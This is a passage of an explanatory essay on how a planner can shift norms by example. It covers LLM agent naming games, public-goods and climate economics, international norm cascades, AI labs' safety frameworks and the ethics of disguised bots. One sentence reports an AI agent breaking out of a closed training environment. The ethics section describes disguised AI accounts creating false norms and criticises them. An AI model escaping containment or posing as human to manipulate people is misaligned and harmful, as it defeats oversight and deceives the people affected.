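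Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to change the group's convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3-70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama-2-70B. With Llama-3.1-70B, a population that started on the weaker convention abandoned it without any committed agents. The test conditions differed slightly between models, but not nearly enough to explain this range.

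Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass, or the smallest committed minority that can replace one convention with another, for every pair within several sets of conventions, including colours, shapes and words for emotions. They estimated how a model responds to each possible recent history and used this to calculate what a large population of such agents would do. In one DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3 per cent was enough to replace one emotion word with another, but reversing the change took over 63 per cent. For another pair, the figures were closer, at 21 and 29 per cent. Some conventions could not replace certain others however many agents promoted them. They also found that committed agents can sometimes overturn a convention that resists a direct challenge by first establishing an intermediate one.

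The critical mass in these populations therefore depends on the particular change, and a group's resistance to one alternative is weak evidence that it will resist the next. All the options carried the same reward, so the differences came entirely from how the models responded to the labels and to their own recent histories. A planner should test both making the exact change it wants and reversing it, because a new convention that is easy to establish may also be hard to remove if it proves to be a mistake.

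Flint and colleagues also calculated that, when a third convention was available, committed agents could often stop promoting the new convention before everyone had switched, because the population completed the change without them. In 3 to 13 per cent of cases, however, stopping early left the population on the third convention, which nobody had promoted.

Tests on a small group may mislead a planner about a large one. In Flint and colleagues' populations, the critical mass rose or fell as the number of agents grew, then levelled off. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the number of agents can also change which convention wins, and that this effect differs between models. Larger groups don't seem to be less conformist. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority's pull on three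 models stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

### Negotiation or memory?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the agents in the naming game might be reproducing the outcome of a famous experiment from their training data, which includes a great deal of social science. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked several models about the game, every answer described a game between two players, not one in a population. They also pointed out that an agent following a memorised script would keep to the established convention, so a committed minority could never overturn it.

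This is a good argument against a fixed script, but it doesn't exclude a more general influence from training, such as a shared tendency to favour certain labels. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found evidence of such a tendency. In a naming game with 24 agents and ten possible names, five models agreed on the first name in the list from the first encounter. The agents couldn't have negotiated that, because they had no history yet.

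The agents had all seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, those five models took 75 to 129 encounters to reach a convention, instead of 50, the fewest the test could detect. They still settled on the same name as before. So the agents adjust to one another, but they start with similar preferences because they are copies of the same model. A group of people, or a mixture of different models, would not have that advantage.

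### Can model populations predict people?

If populations of AI agents behaved like people, a planner could rehearse a campaign on them cheaply before trying it on a real group. Bin Tareaf's benchmark tested whether 12 models behave this way. Seven had a measurable critical mass in the tests with committed minorities. It was 20 per cent for two of them, 30 for two and 40 for three, all outside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Two other models kept their convention even when 40 per cent of the population opposed it, two never formed one, and Bin Tareaf didn't run the test on the last.

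The mismatch at the lower end is less clear than it sounds, because the benchmark tried only a few minority sizes. Centola and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the human range, had also allowed for 20 to 30 per cent in groups this small. That range would include four of the seven models. But the method gives 20 per cent with one model and 40 per cent with another, so a planner can't use it to work out how many people it needs unless the planner already knows which model to trust.

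The public goods results are more damaging. Eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the tenth. People's contributions usually fall, whereas seven of the models gave more at the end than at the start, three gave exactly the same and one gave less. The option to punish others raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. A planner who rehearsed in a population of these models might conclude that no example was needed, because cooperation seemed to last without one.

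Irrelevant details in the instructions also affected cooperation. In a game where two agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, swapping the order in which the instructions listed the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports consistent differences between models in how well their agents sustained cooperation over a shared resource. A result from one model and one set of instructions may not apply even to other AI agents.

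Bin Tareaf tested only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may resemble people more closely. But larger models were not reliably more humanlike. Within one family, the largest model was the closest to people in a strategic guessing game but contributed nothing by the end of the public goods game, while smaller models gave everything. Hu and colleagues' agents, which ran on more capable models, did show the human pattern of declining contributions.

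For now, groups of language models are more useful for suggesting what to test on people than for predicting the result. A much simpler simulation did better in the same benchmark. Bin Tareaf programmed agents to follow the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and colleagues had measured in Zurich. The agents' contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of what they could give, a decline that 10 of the 11 language models failed to reproduce.

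## Can one company or country shift the conduct of its whole field?

The evidence on leadership among governments and large companies comes mostly from economic models and history, because researchers can't put either into a laboratory and language models still simulate them poorly. Some of this evidence concerns substitutes, which are actions where one actor's effort can lead the others to do less, such as paying for the village well.

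### When a good example makes others do less

Suppose three countries share a polluted lake. Each benefits from the total amount of cleaning, G, no matter who does it, and pays c for each unit of its own share, g. Its payoff is

B(G) − c × g

The first units of cleaning do the most good, so the benefit of one more unit, B′(G), falls as the lake gets cleaner. A country will pay for more cleaning until that benefit has fallen to the cost, which happens when

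B′(G) = c

This condition depends on the total amount of cleaning, not on who does it. If a planner adds one unit, the others together need to provide one unit less to reach the total they want, so they cut their own cleaning by that amount.

Let B(G) = 10G − G²/2, so that one more unit is worth 10 − G, and let the cost of a unit, c, be 4. Each country then wants a total of 6 units. If they share the work equally, each cleans 2 units and has a payoff of 34. Now suppose one of them, the planner, commits to cleaning 4 units. The other two still want a total of 6, so they clean 1 unit each instead of 2. The lake is no cleaner, the planner's payoff has fallen to 26, and the others' payoffs have risen to 38. The planner can improve the lake only by cleaning more than 6 units, by which point the others have stopped cleaning. Yet all three would be better off sharing about 8.7 units equally than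 sharing 6 equally.

The opposite happens when one country's effort makes the others' effort more valuable. Suppose the three countries are building charging stations for electric lorries that cross their borders, and a station earns more if the neighbours have stations too. Each unit that a country builds earns it 1 + 0.25 × (the others' total), while the cost of building g units is g²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country does best to build

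g = 1 + 0.25 × (the others' total)

Without a planner, each country again provides 2 units. The table compares what happens in the two cases when one country does more.

| Planner provides | Other two clean | Total cleaning | Other two build | Total built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Cleaning the lake involves strategic substitutes, while building charging stations involves strategic complements. Each extra unit of charging stations the planner builds leads the other two countries to add two thirds of a unit between them. Even a selfish country would build 2.5 units instead of 2 if it moved first, because the others' response makes the extra half unit worthwhile. At the lake, a selfish first mover would clean nothing and leave all 6 units to the others.

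As in Lewis's coordination game, the planner in the charging example influences the others partly by changing their incentives. This influence is less like a nudge but more reliable, because it doesn't require the others to admire the planner or feel guilty about doing less.

### Can cutting emissions alone raise the total?

In *Global environmental problems*, the economist Michael Hoel (1991) applied this reasoning to a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. In his analysis, total emissions at best fall by less than the country's extra cut, and at worst rise. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government to act alone.

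*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) sets out the model behind the first result. As at the lake, each country benefits from everyone's cuts and pays for its own, but here each further tonne costs more to cut than the one before. Other countries therefore cancel only part of the planner's extra cut. The share they cancel depends on how quickly the benefit of cutting a further tonne falls compared with how quickly its cost rises. If the two rates are equal, one other country cancels half of the extra cut, and nine others together cancel nine tenths. A planner among ten such countries would have to cut 10 million extra tonnes to lower total emissions by 1 million.

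This is probably too pessimistic for climate change. One country's cut hardly changes the damage done by the next tonne of emissions, so it gives other governments little reason to relax their own efforts. They are more likely to respond through trade. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three parts. The country may free-ride on those cuts. It may also produce more of the polluting goods that other countries have given up, which economists call carbon leakage. The cuts may also change its income, and therefore how much it is willing to pay for a cleaner environment. This third effect can work against the other two, so theory alone doesn't settle whether a country will pollute more or less in response.

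If a country cuts its emissions before negotiating a treaty, total emissions can end up higher than if it had waited. Suppose two countries would each have cut 10 million tonnes in exchange for the other's 10. One of them cuts 6 before the talks begin, and everyone knows it won't reverse the decision. It now has only 4 left to offer, and if the other country offers 4 in return, they cut a total of 14 million tonnes instead of 20. This danger is greatest where a treaty is likely, because without negotiations a country loses no bargaining power by acting early.

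### Lower costs and credible signals

A leader can change how others respond by making the action cheaper for them. In the lake example, the planner cleaned 4 units and the others cut back from 4 units to 2. If the planner's extra work also teaches everyone a better method, and the cost per unit falls from 4 to 2, each country wants a total of 8. The others then clean 4 units, as they did before the planner acted. If the cost falls only to 3, they still clean less than before. Learning therefore has to be quite fast to cancel the free riding, and faster still for the others to do more. But a cheaper method lasts, and countries that join late can use it too.

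Brandt's own answer to Hoel is that a country can show others that cutting emissions is affordable by cutting its own. A country usually wants others to believe that its cuts are expensive, because they will then do more themselves. But if costs are similar everywhere, a country that discovers that its cuts are cheap wants the others to know, since theirs are probably cheap too. They can't check what it tells them, so it convinces them by cutting its own emissions, much as Hermalin's leader convinces a team by working long hours. Brandt shows that leading always benefits the leader if costs are the same in every country and the leader can learn them exactly and at low cost. Leading is less likely to benefit it when costs are less similar or the information is worse.

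A government known for its environmental idealism will convince few others this way, because they would expect it to cut emissions almost regardless of the sacrifice. A reluctant government, or one that relies on heavy industry, reveals more by cutting them.

Brandt also describes a "curse of the initial mover". Suppose five governments estimate how much the others would cut in response to a good example. The true answer is 10 units, their estimates are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and leading is worthwhile only if the response is at least 15. Only the government that expects 16 will lead, and the others will cut just 10. Bidders who win auctions tend to overpay for the same reason. A planner that is the only one willing to lead should consider whether it is just the most optimistic.

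### Were climate leaders followed?

Governments seem to copy one another's climate laws. Sam Fankhauser, Caterina Gennaioli and Murray Collins examined laws in 66 jurisdictions and found in 2016 that a country was more likely to legislate once others had passed similar laws. Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff found a similar pattern for carbon prices in 2023. They estimated that, for most countries, adopting a carbon price could reduce emissions more abroad than at home, because it encourages other countries to adopt one.

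These results need some discounting. Nobody assigns laws to countries at random, and governments that legislate at about the same time have often read the same scientific reports and signed the same treaties. Members of the European Union also have to adopt some climate laws whatever their neighbours do. Passing a law may also change little in practice.

Countries have been slower to follow leaders in making expensive emissions cuts. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries were to cut their emissions first. The United States never ratified the treaty, Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets when the first ones expired. The European Union later committed to a cut of 20 per cent by 2020 and offered to raise it to 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never did. That offer was conditional,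 so it was not an example in the sense used here, but its failure suggests that other governments would have done little in response to an unconditional cut.

Solar power is the clearest success. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity when panels were very expensive. Demand from Germany, and later from Spain and Italy, encouraged manufacturers to expand, increasingly in China. The price of panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s, and China became by far the largest buyer as well as the largest producer. Chinese industrial policy and earlier research in several countries also contributed, but Germany helped make it cheaper for other countries to adopt solar power, and governments that cared nothing for Germany's example had just as much reason to buy the panels.

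### The life cycle of an international norm

States also adopt norms for reasons that have little to do with cost. In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, advocates they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, usually with an organisation's support. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant, for example, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross.

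If the advocates win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins. Other states then adopt it quickly, even without much pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong and to think well of themselves. States that hold out face criticism and sometimes sanctions. In the last stage, the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone discusses it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and many norms never get that far.

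Women's suffrage fits this account well. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but by 1930 only twenty countries, about a third of the total, had given women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and the great powers of the day came later. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Other countries' example alone therefore seems to have achieved little in the first stage, when a planner would most need it to work.

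Other causes probably contributed to the speed of the second stage. Many states wrote new constitutions after the Second World War or at independence, which made it easier to extend the vote than it would have been under an existing constitution. Japan gave women the vote under American occupation, so its decision was hardly a free response to New Zealand's example.

The nuclear weapons ban fits the theory much less well. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. By 2025, more than 70 had joined it, which is over a third of the world's states. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, nor has any NATO member. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for such failures by adding that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. This makes the theory more plausible but less useful for prediction, because observers may disagree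 about which states are critical until they see what happens.

The campaign against land mines shows the same difficulty. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban. Britain and France, both producers of mines, joined them in the middle of that year, and South Africa's support under Mandela influenced other African governments. More than 120 states signed the treaty that December. The norm spread without the United States, Russia and China, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that their opposition may even have helped it, because the campaigners and the leading states organised the cascade without them. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. A norm may not last if the most dangerous neighbour hasn't adopted it and the other states come to feel threatened.

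The one-third figure also differs from the critical mass in the naming experiments, where Centola and colleagues' confederates kept using the new name whatever anyone else did. States that adopt a norm early may abandon it, and they differ greatly in influence. A planner that is a critical state may achieve more by changing its conduct than dozens of other states could.

### A "race to the top" among AI developers

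Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has long argued that one careful company can improve the conduct of its industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the claim, calls this a "race to the top", in which companies come to compete on safety (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes both showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring other companies along.

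Amodei's best example of the market-like forces is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies reportedly take much more interest in the practice, and Amodei mentions a similar effect among customers and the media. Amodei gives no figures, but if the account is right, the other companies are responding more to losing recruits than to Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

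Anthropic's early restraint did not inspire other companies to follow, perhaps because hardly anyone could see it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic.

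Published safety frameworks are a better test. In these documents, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will need if a model has them. Anthropic was the first to publish one, and others followed, but governments soon became involved.

| Date | Step | Influence other than imitation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its responsible scaling policy | Britain is preparing an AI safety summit |
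| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Britain has asked companies for their safety policies |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and 16 companies promise to have one | Governments host the Seoul summit |
| Early 2025 | Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others publish theirs | The deadline agreed in Seoul |
| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish a framework | Law |

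The Seoul commitments, which Open Philanthropy also describes, are a good reason not to credit Anthropic with the frameworks of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most plausible imitators of Anthropic, since their early documents share the basic idea of tying safeguards to tested abilities. But both companies were in contact with the same outside researchers as Anthropic and may have taken the idea from them. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei said that Anthropic had often caused other companies to follow, though "not always".

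Companies have found it easier to copy each other's safety policies than to keep the promises in them. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short, partly because its competitors had made no such commitment. Both companies behaved like conditional cooperators, making their own restraint depend partly on what their competitors did.

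### The exchange of November and December 2026

The best evidence of one company responding to another is a pair of disclosures. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well its models had learned to predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent, and linked to Amodei's September essay when making that point (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the equivalent record for Claude. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described this as responding "in kind".

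Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits for this measure, called pretraining loss or perplexity, and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. The measure has some value as a warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss, where lower is better, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

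Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan added that companies could easily manipulate their loss figures, and might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

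Anthropic also has an interest in rejecting a simple limit. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity and would make them seem closer to any limit. Kaplan's examples are persuasive anyway. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026), who have no model to protect, also judged that a perplexity limit would be useful but weaker than other ways of slowing down. Still, companies can hardly follow one another's restraint until they agree on how to measure it.

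So far, Anthropic's rivals have copied little of its actual restraint. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. OpenAI published its own principles the same day, but they didn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In September, OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while because an agent had broken out of a closed training environment. That accident explains the pause better than Anthropic's example does.

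### Does taking part speed up the race?

A developer that wants to lead on safety has to build powerful models, or other developers will have little reason to watch it. Amodei accepts that being ahead helps Anthropic raise other developers' standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore leading two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the first doesn't justify the second if even the best current practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one, which Mowshowitz thinks weakens the case for being first.

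Some evidence supports the critics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast over the past year, mostly because Anthropic was using its own AI in research, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026). The article also reports complaints that Anthropic had earlier lobbied against some stricter safety rules. A company spokesperson replied that its position on regulating before harm occurs had changed in recent years. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects more generally to letting the industry police itself, and notes that the company asking everyone to slow down is winning.

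It is much harder to know what would have happened without Anthropic. The ChatGPT episode suggests that the race would have begun anyway, but it doesn't show how fast the race would have gone with one fewer strong competitor. Safety practices and speed each seem to be complements in the earlier sense, since each company has reason to match its rivals. But a developer that raises both can't assume that the others will copy them equally. The safety practices that spread most widely were easy ones, such as publishing a framework, whereas a company that falls behind on capability can lose customers.

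A company gives up more by holding back a model, and here the companies themselves seem to doubt that others would follow their example. OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own.

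## Does the planner have to be open about what it is doing?

Anthropic says publicly that it tries to lead by example, but many of the planners in the experiments above were hidden. Centola and colleagues' confederates posed as ordinary players, and so did most of Shirado and Christakis's bots in the colouring puzzle. A planner outside the laboratory has to decide whether hiding its role is acceptable, and estimate how much influence it would lose by being open.

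### The charge of manipulation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a well-known case against nudging in 2010. A nudge leaves every option open, so it doesn't reduce freedom in the narrow sense, but they argue that it may still reduce autonomy, meaning people's control over how they weigh their options and choose. They worry about policies that "take advantage of people's psychological foibles" (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). People can see an order and campaign against it, but someone who takes fruit because it was at eye level may never know that anybody influenced them. Hausman and Welch conclude that, at least on the face of it, attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation threaten liberty, broadly understood, as much as open coercion does (quoted in Gingerich 2015).

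Sunstein replies that some influence is unavoidable. The cafeteria manager has to put the fruit somewhere, and every arrangement favours some foods. But an accidental arrangement isn't an attempt to steer anyone, so this reply is only a partial defence of deliberate ones. Sunstein and Thaler also hold that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. This is a fairly weak requirement, because an official can be willing to defend a nudge without ever mentioning it. The philosopher Luc Bovens wanted everyone to be able to "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". Fruit at eye level passes that test, since an attentive customer can see where it is and guess why.

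### A real act with a hidden motive

The charge seems to apply much less to a planner that merely behaves well. When the planner puts a token in the common pot, the other players really are better off, and they can judge for themselves how to respond. The planner also can't avoid having some influence here, because every member of the group has to contribute some amount, even if it is zero.

But people follow an example partly because of what they infer from it, and they may infer something false if they don't know the planner's purpose. A follower who returns a favour believes that the planner made a sacrifice, which is false if the planner is a program with no use for money. A follower who takes the contribution as evidence that a project is good is mistaken if the planner supports every project. A follower who takes the contribution as a sign of how generous the group is learns nothing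 about the other members if the planner joined in order to be generous.

A hidden motive isn't always deceptive. People rarely explain why they are being generous, and parents who mind their table manners in front of their children haven't lied to anyone. A reasonable rule is that the planner should disclose its purpose if knowing it would change how others respond. In 1929, the publicist Edward Bernays, working for the American Tobacco Company, arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade as a gesture of women's freedom. The women really did smoke, but newspaper readers might have responded differently if they had known a cigarette company was involved.

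### Making a minority look common

A planner with many disguised actors can also mislead people about how common a behaviour is. Suppose 5 of the 100 people on a forum do something, and the planner adds 20 accounts that all do it. Users now see 25 out of 120 accounts doing it, or 21 per cent, when the figure among real people is 5 per cent. This is in effect a false norm message, and is harder to check than a printed one.

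AI agents make such disguises easy, and a planner can give the agents profiles that resemble the people it wants to influence. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, cite estimates that machines make up 1 to 15 per cent of users on platforms such as X, and research suggesting that people are bad at recognising them. Disguised accounts therefore fail Bovens's test, even if the planner is willing to defend its goal in public.

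How much harm a false impression of what others are doing causes depends on the situation. In a coordination game, the impression can become true, because the new convention really is common once everyone has switched. Only those who switched early lose by believing in it too soon. In the public goods game, someone who gives because others seem to be giving loses money, and the belief may never become true.

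The planner may also have the least need to disguise itself in coordination games, since the bots in the colouring puzzle helped about as much when the players knew about them.

### Does disclosure weaken a nudge?

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". Researchers test this by giving some people a nudge with a message explaining it and others the same nudge without the message. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 such comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 on a scale much like d (plausible range 0.01 to 0.23).

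That advantage may not be real. Two corrections for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects reduced it to −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, but a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that included a group with no nudge. The safest conclusion is that disclosure did little harm in these studies.

About 88 per cent of the comparisons involved defaults, which are options that apply unless people change them. Defaults work partly because people don't bother to change them, which has little to do with following an example. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes a few tests with norm messages, which are more relevant. Disclosure made no difference in an experiment on charitable giving or in a field study of snack choices. It also made no difference to people's intentions to get vaccinated,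 but the norm message itself hadn't raised those intentions.

The main exception is an experiment in which a norm message encouraged people to choose a high-risk, high-payoff lottery. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, found that the message had less effect when participants knew about it and its purpose. Both the original effect and its weakening appeared only among men. The researchers found this pattern by dividing up their sample, so it may be due to chance.

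Michaelsen gives several reasons not to rely on the reassuring results. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure. Some people also notice a nudge without being told. In two experiments, about a third of participants noticed that the researchers had preselected an option, and disclosure raised this to almost 60 per cent. By a rough calculation, only about 27 in every 100 participants learned of the nudge from the disclosure, so any effect of knowing about the nudge would appear at about a quarter of its true size.

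Participants may also have complied to please the researchers. The most common task was to answer extra survey questions without pay, which is a favour to the researchers who wrote the disclosure. One disclosure was closer to a plea for help than an explanation, because it said that participants who complied would guarantee that the researchers could achieve their objectives.

A planner seems to do better by being open than by being found out. In some studies, people thought less of whoever had nudged them when they learned about it afterwards, but telling them in advance usually did no such damage. According to the University of Pennsylvania, a review of 87 tests found that disclosure helped in 38 per cent and had no effect in 60 per cent. In that review, the only kind of disclosure that clearly made a nudge more effective was explaining how it works. A planner could, for example, tell the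 group that it is giving first because it expects others to give more once somebody has started.

Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz argue that people who still follow a nudge once they understand it presumably don't object to it. If a nudge stops working once people understand it, a government can use it only in secret, which is illegitimate. This is usually a good test of whether people object to a norm, but they may also stop cooperating because they dislike who the planner is rather than the norm itself.

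### When people know that the planner is a machine

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on this question in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. This game is a two-player version of the public goods game in which each player either cooperates or refuses. About half of the participants played with a bot and half with a person, and the researchers told roughly half of each group that they had the other kind of partner.

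Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with people, mainly because cooperation between people declined while the bots kept it steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, so bots that people recognised as bots lost their whole advantage. Another 190 participants knew they were playing with a bot and read that people do better if they treat it as a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

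The bots rewarded cooperation and punished prolonged defection, so they weren't leading by unconditional example. When a bot earned less than its target, it gradually lowered the target and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so a small initial prejudice against bots could have had lasting effects. But the bots' programming can't explain why people also cooperated less with human partners whom the researchers had described as bots.

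Makovi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only human players. Almost 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with the pot multiplied by 1.6. The researchers truthfully told some participants that their three partners were human and falsely told others that all three were machines. The table gives the plausible range for how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

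| What participants could see or do | Reduction in contributions (tokens) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's result | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only the combination removed the gap. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people who thought they were playing with machines tended to give less after earning several rewards, to test whether the rewards would continue, and that the possibility of punishment discouraged this. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that the gap with both rewards and punishments was significantly smaller than with rewards alone, but not significantly smaller than with punishments alone. In any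 case, a planner without power can't introduce rewards or punishments.

These two experiments seem to conflict with Mutzner and colleagues' finding that an AI label made no detectable difference. The most likely explanation is that the label's effect depends on how many of their partners people think are machines. The label reduced cooperation when people thought they were playing only with machines, but Mutzner and colleagues' participants thought that at most one of their three partners was an AI. Makovi and colleagues also told some participants that just one or two of their partners were machines, and those participants contributed as much as people who thought their groups were entirely human.

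People may care about who receives the money. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found in an experiment with 1,198 people that participants reciprocated more with a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. In a group of four, each token a person contributes gives the other three members 0.4 each, so other people gain 0.8 in total if one of those members is a machine and nothing if all three are. Concern about who receives the money can't be the whole explanation, because contributions didn't fall even when people thought that two of their partners were machines and only 0.4 would go to another person.

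A planner that adds one artificial member to a human group therefore probably loses little by labelling it as artificial. But in both experiments with mixed groups, participants saw only the group's result, not what the supposed machine gave. A planner that leads by example wants people to see what it does, and neither experiment tested whether people would follow a visible example less if they knew it came from a machine.

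Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might agree to let bots pass as human to improve cooperation. A bot can't ask permission during a conversation without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, though they consider disguised bots harder to justify. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could harm them.

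The comparison with auditions is particularly weak for a planner that wants to change a norm. When members of a group treat an actor's behaviour as evidence of what people like them do, they need to know whether the actor is an ordinary member. A disguise hides this, whereas an audition screen hides facts that are irrelevant to how well someone plays.

### Who chooses the norm?

Openness doesn't settle whether a norm is worth spreading. The seed that Hsing and colleagues trained to argue for defection worked about as well as the one that argued for cooperation. Even a planner with good intentions may impose an expert's idea of how other people should live.

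The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in *Understanding Norms and Changing Them* (2018), distinguishes diagnosing and supporting norms from designing them. Design may be necessary because, as John Stuart Mill warned, norms can coerce people. But design is complex, so Muldoon suggests emphasising public deliberation, as Antanas Mockus did when he was mayor of Bogotá. If the people who will live with a norm help to choose it, the planner's example helps them carry out their own decision rather than one that experts made for them. The psychologist Denise de Ridder argues in *Community nudges* (2025) that involving communities may also increase their commitment, though the evidence so far is preliminary. Asking people what they want can help in some groups, as the poll did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment.

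Participation works best as a justification when the norm affects only the group. Four selfish players who voted before a public goods game would all choose a rule that everyone gives, because each would earn more that way. But the corrupt police officers in Acemoglu and Jackson's example might all vote to keep taking bribes, which would harm the public. People outside the group who are harmed by a norm therefore need a say too. Members who are afraid to criticise the norm openly also need a say, which is a reason to use a secret ballot as well as a meeting. Somebody still has to decide who votes and which norms are on the ballot, and a planner that controls either decision can get the result it wants.

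### Holding the planner to account

Voters can remove a government, but only if they know what it has been doing. A general announcement is enough when a government buys electric cars to set an example, since everyone can see whose cars they are. It isn't enough when officials pose as residents in an online discussion, because readers can't tell which comments to discount. A government also has the power to punish, so people may take its example as an unspoken order. It has to make clear that it won't punish those who don't follow the example.

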